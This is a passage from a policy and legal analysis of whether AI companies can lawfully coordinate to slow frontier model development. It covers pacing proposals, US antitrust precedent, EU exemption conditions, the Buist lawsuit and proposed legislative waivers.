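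The most concrete proposal for joint limits came on 30 November, the day Anthropic announced its delay. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reports that Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, suggested that companies agree on how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise the limit only after showing adequate safeguards. They proposed measuring ability by perplexity, which is based on how well a model predicts text. Kaplan replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, publishing Anthropic's figures and offering to work together. But he argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to manipulate. Companies bound by it would also turn to more reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which a model learns from rewards.

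This exchange is more useful than the endorsements because the two companies discussed what a pacing agreement would measure. Kaplan's last objection resembles Gan's result on compulsory safety spending: in both, companies respond to a rule by putting more effort into whatever it doesn't restrict. The companies have not yet agreed on a measure that would avoid this.

### What people want and what customers buy

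64% of American adults think AI is developing too fast, and only 8% think it is developing too slowly (AP-NORC, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 2026). If they chose AI products on that basis, a cautious company would gain customers.

Anthropic earns most of its revenue from companies that build its models into their own products, Amodei told Big Technology (*The Making of Dario Amodei*). The company's revenue rose from an annual rate of $1.4 billion in March 2025 to nearly $4.5 billion in July. Business buyers may value a careful supplier because they do not want a model that leaks their data or breaks into other companies' systems. They have much less reason to pay for protection against a catastrophe that would harm everyone, because one customer's choice of supplier hardly changes the risk.

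Anthropic's growth shows that a company with a reputation for caution can sell a great deal, but not that customers paid for the caution, because Anthropic was also a market leader in AI tools for programmers. Separating the effects of caution and market position would take a choice experiment with business buyers, or a comparison of sales before and after a company adopted a particular safety measure with sales at a rival that did not adopt it. Neither seems to be publicly available. Now that Anthropic's shares trade on the stock market, it will have to publish more regular figures, though probably not in enough detail to settle the question.

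The poll is better evidence of support for a law. People can want all AI companies to slow down and still use the fastest model available, just as they can buy a polluting product and still be better off if it disappeared for everyone. They may also not know which company is most careful.

### Restraint by a company that is ahead

Karpf's broader criticism is that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei asked everyone to slow down. He believes Amodei is sincere, but argues that each of the proposals benefits Anthropic and that the company will revise them if they get in its way. A law requiring the tests Anthropic already runs would add little to its costs and more to its rivals'. Karpf also observes that Amodei was not worried enough to delay going public.

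This weakens one clue that helps in other industries, which is support for a law that binds every company. Poultry farmers who support such a law probably want the joint change, but the leading AI company may support a law that slows everyone because it wants safety or because it wants to keep its lead.

The details of a proposal can help to distinguish the motives behind it. A limit on capability, of the kind that both Amodei and OpenAI have proposed, binds the leader first and lets the others catch up. A waiting period after each new model slows all the companies more evenly, which better preserves their order. Amodei pointed out in a 2025 statement that Anthropic had supported exempting companies with revenue under $500 million a year from California's AI safety law, SB 53. That counts against the suspicion that Anthropic uses regulation to keep out start-ups, but not against the suspicion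 that it wants to hold back OpenAI and Google, whose revenues are far above the threshold.

A company also loses less by holding back when it is ahead. Anthropic kept Mythos off the general market while it was months ahead in the relevant skill, and postponed pretraining three weeks after releasing two new models. In the laboratory races of Fernández Domingos and Han, the participants who took risks were those who had fallen behind. Anthropic's actions so far are therefore good evidence that a leader can pause for a few weeks without serious loss, but they tell us little about what a company in third place would do. A rival could overtake Anthropic before the delay ends in January. If one did, and Anthropic extended the delay because its safety work was unfinished, that would be the first real sign that an AI company will hold back when it has a lot to lose.

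## Whether antitrust law can accept the argument for AI safety

US antitrust law may forbid AI companies from agreeing to slow down, even if they can prove that any company slowing down alone would lose ground to its rivals. It has no equivalent of the EU's four conditions for exempting an agreement, and the Supreme Court has refused to let competitors defend an agreement by arguing that competition endangers the public.

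### What the Sherman Act forbids

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law on agreements between competitors, prohibits "every contract, combination ..., or conspiracy, in restraint of trade". Courts judge most agreements under the rule of reason, weighing the harm to competition against the benefits. A few kinds of agreement are illegal per se, which means a plaintiff only has to prove that competitors made the agreement, and the court will not consider their reasons. Price fixing is the best-known example. Agreeing to limit output is another, because reducing supply raises prices much as fixing them does.

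Felstead, a legal researcher at the Center for Law & AI Risk, points out that a joint pause is, in form, an agreement between competitors to stop developing and releasing products. A court that saw it as an output restriction could condemn it without considering any argument about safety.

An agreement to limit improvements to AI models would be an unusual output restriction, since the companies could still sell as much access to their existing models as customers wanted. That gives a court some grounds to apply the rule of reason instead of treating the agreement as illegal per se. But customers pay for improvement too, so the companies could not count on a court doing so.

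The penalties also make company lawyers cautious. Private plaintiffs can claim three times their losses, often on behalf of a large class of customers. State attorneys general can sue even if federal officials have decided not to.

### The engineers who argued from safety

*National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978) is the precedent that most threatens the companies' argument. The society's code of ethics forbade engineers to bid against one another on price. The society defended the ban by arguing that price competition would lower the quality of engineering and endanger public health and safety. This argument closely resembles the claim about first-mover disadvantage, since a careful engineer would presumably lose contracts to one who cut corners.

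The Supreme Court called the defence "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Congress had decided that competition produces better results, so the society could not argue that its own industry was an exception. AI companies would face the same obstacle in American courts, even with strong evidence of a first-mover disadvantage. That evidence would be more useful in Europe, where it would help them show the European Commission that an agreement was indispensable.

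Felstead suggests that a court might be more lenient toward a monitored pause that begins only when an AI model fails a safety test, because the dangers of AI are catastrophic and widespread, and most of the people exposed to them are not party to any sale. But a collapsing bridge also kills people who never hired the engineer, so AI differs mostly in scale. The Supreme Court said in 1978 that making exceptions for potentially dangerous goods and services would amount to repealing the Sherman Act.

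The safety test is probably a better way to distinguish the two cases. The engineers banned competitive bidding on every project, however safe, while a pause of this kind would affect only models that had shown a specific danger. This difference would not overcome the Court's objection to safety as a defence, but it might persuade a judge that the companies had not simply agreed to compete less.

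### Three ways to pause together

Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett have designed the most developed scheme for such a pause. It has five steps, as Felstead describes it:

1. Evaluators test the most capable models for dangerous abilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer pauses work on it.
3. Other developers learn of the failure and pause work on similar models.
4. The developers investigate the dangerous ability and find ways to reduce the risk.
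5. Work resumes once the models meet safety thresholds set in advance.

Companies could run the scheme in several ways, which differ in how much a company that pauses can rely on its rivals.

| Version | What holds rivals to the pause | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | Public pressure | Low, because there is no agreement |
| Shared auditor | Each company's contract with the same auditor, who runs the tests and triggers pauses | Intermediate |
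| Formal agreement | The companies' promises to one another | High, and possibly illegal per se |

The voluntary version is the safest legally, but it does the least to reduce first-mover disadvantage, because public pressure alone may not convince a company that its rivals will pause. The auditor's contracts offer more assurance without requiring the companies to promise one another anything. But one company's failed test would still stop another company's work, so Felstead thinks a court could treat the separate contracts as a joint restraint.

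He says that commitment, notification, verification and penalties for defection could make a pause work, but would also help to prove an illegal agreement. A binding commitment makes a company more confident that its rivals will pause, but gives a plaintiff a document showing what they agreed. Verification shortens the time a rival can secretly race ahead, but its records show competitors monitoring one another's output. Penalties discourage cheating, as they do in a cartel.

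The legal risk therefore depends partly on whether the companies are in a coordination game or a prisoner's dilemma. In a coordination game they might need only reliable information about one another, but in a prisoner's dilemma they would also need penalties, which would make their agreement look much more like a cartel.

Companies could try to supply the information without an agreement by each publishing its own policy and the findings of outside evaluators, like those Anthropic has invited in. Each company could then decide separately how to respond to the others. But a public offer that others publicly accept may itself count as an agreement.

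A promise in OpenAI's charter shows how easily a company can go from acting alone to making an agreement with a competitor. If a safety-conscious project comes close to building artificial general intelligence first, OpenAI promises to stop competing with it and start assisting it. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, observes that a promise only to stop competing might be purely unilateral. Assistance would presumably need the other project's consent, and the two could then have an agreement to restrict output.

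### A pacing agreement under the European conditions

European law would let AI companies make the argument that American courts resist. Suppose three companies that supply most of the European market agree that for six months they will not train any model more capable than their current best, and let independent evaluators check that they comply. This is a pacing agreement, in which AI companies agree to slow, limit or pause the development of more capable models. Article 101(1) expressly prohibits agreements that limit technical development, so the companies would need an exemption.

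To show **efficiency gains**, the companies would have to identify the danger, explain what safety work they would do in the six months, and estimate how much it would help. A pause in which nobody does such work delays the danger without reducing it. They could count only the improvement over what they would have done anyway. If one company had already planned to wait six weeks, its first six weeks of waiting would not be a benefit of the agreement.

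The result of Gan's model depended heavily on the starting risk Gan chose, which shows how uncertain the estimate would be. An authority should probably give more weight to narrower evidence, such as tests showing that a known method of misuse stops working after a few months of repairs.

#### Whether users get a fair share

Users would lose six months of access to better models. If the next model is worth €20 a month more to the average user than the current one, the delay would cost that user €120. The agreement passes the fair-share test if users gain at least as much from lower risk.

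If the pause reduces the chance of a disaster that would cost the average user €50,000, that chance has to fall by only 0.24 percentage points to make up for the €120. If the danger is instead a wave of cyberattacks that would cost the average user €500, the chance has to fall by 24 points, which is much less plausible. If the victims are mostly people who don't use these products, as with many fake intimate images, preventing the harm will do little to compensate users.

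The loss could also last longer than the pause. If every later model also arrives six months late, and the lag costs users €20 a month for ten years, they lose €2,400. To offset that, the chance of the €50,000 disaster has to fall by 4.8 percentage points.

These figures are invented, but they show a problem with applying the test to catastrophes. If the disaster is large enough, even a tiny reduction in its probability can justify almost any restriction. An authority should therefore ask for the strongest evidence on how much the agreement changes the probability, because companies can make the rest of the calculation favourable just by describing a large enough disaster.

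If the pause freed computing power, companies could compensate users more directly by using it to cut prices or raise usage limits on existing models. Each company would have to set its own prices, since an agreement on prices would create a separate antitrust problem.

#### Whether the restriction is indispensable

First-mover disadvantage matters most here, because the companies would have to explain why each could not wait six months on its own. They would also have to explain why milder measures would not work. For example, a restricted release like that of Mythos might be enough, unless the danger arises inside the company.

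Each part of the agreement needs its own justification. For example, evaluators may need to see details of a company's training runs, but its competitors probably do not. If the companies describe a coordination game, in which each would want to comply as long as the others did, an authority should ask why they need penalties.

The last condition, that competition must survive, is easier to meet. During a six-month pause, the companies could still compete on price, reliability and the products they build around existing models. An indefinite limit on capability would be harder to defend because capability is a large part of what they compete on now. A short delay after a failed test seems the pacing agreement most likely to qualify, while an open-ended limit on research probably would not on present evidence.

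### What proof an authority should demand

A company should have to show more than an executive's statement that it cannot slow down alone. The most useful evidence would be records that it made for its own purposes before it asked for permission:

- sales and staff departures during earlier delays, including the 18 days for which, according to Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, export controls applied to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models;
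- board papers showing how long the company planned to wait if its rivals did nothing;
- forecasts of what it would earn if all of them waited;
- estimates of how soon companies outside the agreement could catch up.

The second item could limit how much the authority has to approve. Anthropic promised to wait 14 days before using a new model for capability research, and Amodei proposes a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days. If 14 days really is the longest Anthropic can wait alone, it would need an agreement only for the remaining 46 to 76 days. If it could wait 40 days alone, the agreement should cover only the remaining 20 to 50.

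Just Security gives an example that would be fairly easy to check. Through an executive order, the government asks American companies to let it examine new models for 30 days before release, but does not require them to. Several companies might be willing to allow more time but fear losing ground if they did so alone. Officials could privately ask each company how long it would allow by itself, and how long if its closest rivals did the same, then compare the answers with what the companies did.

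But demanding all this before every pause would be a mistake. If evaluators find that a model can help someone build a biological weapon, companies shouldn't have to wait for a study of lost sales before pausing. An authority could let them pause for a few weeks on evidence of the danger alone, and require full proof of first-mover disadvantage only if they wanted to extend the pause. Those weeks would also provide some of the missing evidence.

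### The request for a waiver

In December 2024 the US Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which share responsibility for federal antitrust law, withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors, leaving companies with less guidance. In 2026 they opened a joint public inquiry into possible replacements. RAND, the Mercatus Center and several other research organisations asked the agencies to cover AI safety. In April Omeed Assefi, the acting head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, said that the United States should be "a giant" in AI, but that companies should not break the rules on information-sharing and collaboration (Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026)).

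Amodei wrote in his September essay that it would help if the government mediated discussions between the companies, or at least enabled them. The government would not need to take part, he wrote, but it would need to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (Associated Press, 2026) reports Altman's reply that OpenAI did not need to wait for an antitrust exemption or a new law to begin.

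The two statements can be reconciled. Altman was talking about starting work that would give people confidence in safety, and much of that work may already be lawful. Amodei asked for protection for conversations, which is less than permission to slow down together. But competitors who settle in conversation how fast each will develop its products could be making an agreement that the law forbids, and a waiver that covers only conversations might not protect what follows from them.

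Some later accounts describe a much larger request. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies had approached Congress and federal regulators about a "broad exemption" that would allow a coordinated slowdown.

The "moat" in that headline is a barrier that protects established companies from new ones. Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, had made the same argument on 15 September, three days after Amodei's essay. Speaking for himself and without naming a company, he said "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that want both an exemption and new regulation (Godoy (2026), in *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). He thought the regulation would keep out challengers. Ferguson does not oppose all guidance, since he had voted against withdrawing the old guidelines.

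His suspicion is reasonable where the rules cost a start-up proportionately more than they cost Anthropic or Google. It applies less well to a pause by the leading companies, because that gives everyone else time to catch up. A pause would protect the leading companies only if outsiders had to stop too, or if the companies shared something valuable that outsiders could not get. An authority could guard against such exclusive sharing by requiring the companies to publish their safety methods.

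Critics on the left also objected to the request for an exemption. Hanley and Rao (2026) called it "a ruse" in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, but proposed a way to structure safety talks.

### *Buist v. Anthropic*

On 18 September, four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI in a federal court in California. They want to represent subscribers across the country, and ask for triple damages and an order against the alleged agreement. They allege that the companies agreed to improve their products more slowly than they would have under competition, so subscribers would get less for their money. This is the same loss that Europe's fair-share test would measure, but if the court treats the agreement as illegal per se, the plaintiffs do not have to compare the loss with any gain in safety.

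The complaint relies on public statements and press reports, and contains no leaked documents. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) explains that the complaint treats Amodei's essay as an offer and his rivals' replies as acceptance. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, then confirmed that OpenAI had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The plaintiffs argue that Amodei's request for a waiver shows the companies knew they were coordinating, and that Altman's refusal to wait for one shows intent. They do not allege that the safety concerns are fake.

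The companies can argue that they supported a slowdown but did not promise one. Nobody publicly agreed on a date, a limit or a penalty. This vagueness made the endorsements a weak assurance to rivals, but it helps the companies' defence. The plaintiffs may also struggle to show what they lost, since Anthropic released two new models in November.

The plaintiffs might now present Anthropic's decision to postpone pretraining as carrying out the alleged agreement, while Anthropic could reply that it acted before any rival did. A company worried about such claims has a reason not to say that its restraint depends on what others do, even though saying so might help the others trust it.

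No news of a ruling, settlement or dismissal seems to have appeared by early December, so the case is probably still at an early stage. It has already shown that asking openly for permission is risky, because plaintiffs can use the request as evidence.

### The case for an exemption

The argument for an exemption is strongest when one company's restraint achieves almost nothing by itself. Chinese developers have copied abilities from American models through distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. If three American companies have similar models and two of them limit access, a Chinese developer can still copy the third. Just Security argues that a limited release would work only if the companies coordinated it, and that this coordination could resemble an illegal output restriction.

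Chris Meserole, who directs the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety group, said antitrust concerns had kept its members from even discussing how to counter distillation. He represents companies that would benefit from looser rules, but his account is more specific than the survey answers about legal risk in other industries.

The *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), which Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks introduced in the U.S. Senate on 23 July, would protect both exchanges of information and agreements to delay AI. It covers six kinds of risk, including help with weapons, loss of human control, and AI that improves itself in a way that creates such dangers. Before starting a joint delay, companies would have to tell the Justice Department in writing what the risk was and what they planned to restrict. If sued, the companies would have to prove that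 they had acted in good faith and only to reduce the risk.

The bill is much less demanding than the European conditions in other respects. Companies would not have to show that they could not act alone, that a milder measure would fail, or that users gained enough to make up for their loss. They would have to notify the department but not wait for its approval. The bill sets no limit on how long a delay could last. The Attorney General could ask a court to stop an agreement that was likely to increase the covered risks overall, for example by letting a reckless developer catch up. The notices would stay secret, so plaintiffs could not use them as the *Buist* complaint uses Amodei's essay, but users also could not learn from them why a product was late.

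According to *Sens. Banks and Schiff Introduce Bill to Help American AI Companies* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026), the bill explicitly prohibits price fixing and other abuses. In the bill's text, that prohibition applies only to exchanges of information. A price agreement attached to a joint delay would probably still lose protection, because reducing risk would not be its exclusive purpose, but the sponsors could easily extend the prohibition to joint delays.

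The Just Security article describes abuse as very unlikely under these safeguards. It comes from the Law Reform Institute, which advised the sponsors, so it is not a neutral source. Good faith is a weak safeguard against the problem Schinkel and Spiegel identified, because companies can sincerely want safety and still agree on less of it than they would have provided as rivals.

Felstead's proposal would come closer to the European approach. Congress could amend the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, which already treats joint research projects more leniently, to allow output restrictions that demonstrably reduce risk. The process would be public, time-limited and open to review.

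Congress has also considered an exemption in other legislation. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reports that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill earlier in the year. In the House, Bob Latta's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* would have protected exchanges of information used to coordinate delays. Congress had not enacted an exemption when the *Buist* plaintiffs filed their complaint.

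### Guidance, existing law and regulation

Agency guidance would be quicker to write and easier to correct than an exemption. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) reports the answers of a group of experts questioned in November, most commonly that AI companies need no exemption but would benefit from guidance. One expert wanted the agencies to reply promptly to companies that ask about a specific plan, and warned that industries have long used safety to excuse anticompetitive standards. The agencies could say, for instance, that they would apply the rule of reason to a pause triggered by a failed test.

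But guidance does not bind private plaintiffs, so it would not have stopped the *Buist* lawsuit. In 2014 the agencies announced that antitrust should not prevent companies from sharing information about cyberattacks, yet Congress still found it necessary to pass a law the following year. Another of the Chamber's experts made the more basic objection that *Professional Engineers* may prevent officials from weighing safety against lost competition at all. Once officials accept safety as a justification, they could go on to accept other social aims.

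Opponents of changing antitrust law can point out that AI companies already cooperate on safety under it. Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that companies have more room for joint safety work than the dispute over a waiver suggests. OpenAI and Anthropic evaluated each other's released models in 2025, and members of the Frontier Model Forum share some safety information with each other. Companies can also work through standard-setting bodies, ask the Justice Department to review a plan, or use the joint research law, which requires courts to judge their joint research under the rule of reason.

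These routes suit joint testing and shared research, where the economic case for cooperation is strongest because of the spillovers between companies. They are much less useful for a pause, since the joint research law excludes agreements that restrict output. Official reviews can also take months. Existing law therefore seems adequate for much safety work but not for a pause, where first-mover disadvantage is likely to be greatest.

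A binding law would make an agreement unnecessary. If Congress required developers to stop when their models reached a specified level of danger, companies that stopped would be obeying the law rather than conspiring. They would not need to prove a first-mover disadvantage, trust one another's promises or punish companies that broke them. The law could also bind companies that would never have signed an agreement. One of the Chamber's experts preferred legislation because, in that expert's view, the major developers had already shown that they lack the incentive to avoid dangers to society.

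Such a law would be hard to pass, and its thresholds would be hard to keep up to date. Felstead saw no sign in June that one was imminent, and in September Trump rejected the companies' calls for regulation. A law would also have limited force over developers abroad. Still, if Congress enacted the waiting period that Amodei proposed in November, it would bind every American company at the frontier, and the companies would not need an antitrust waiver to observe it.
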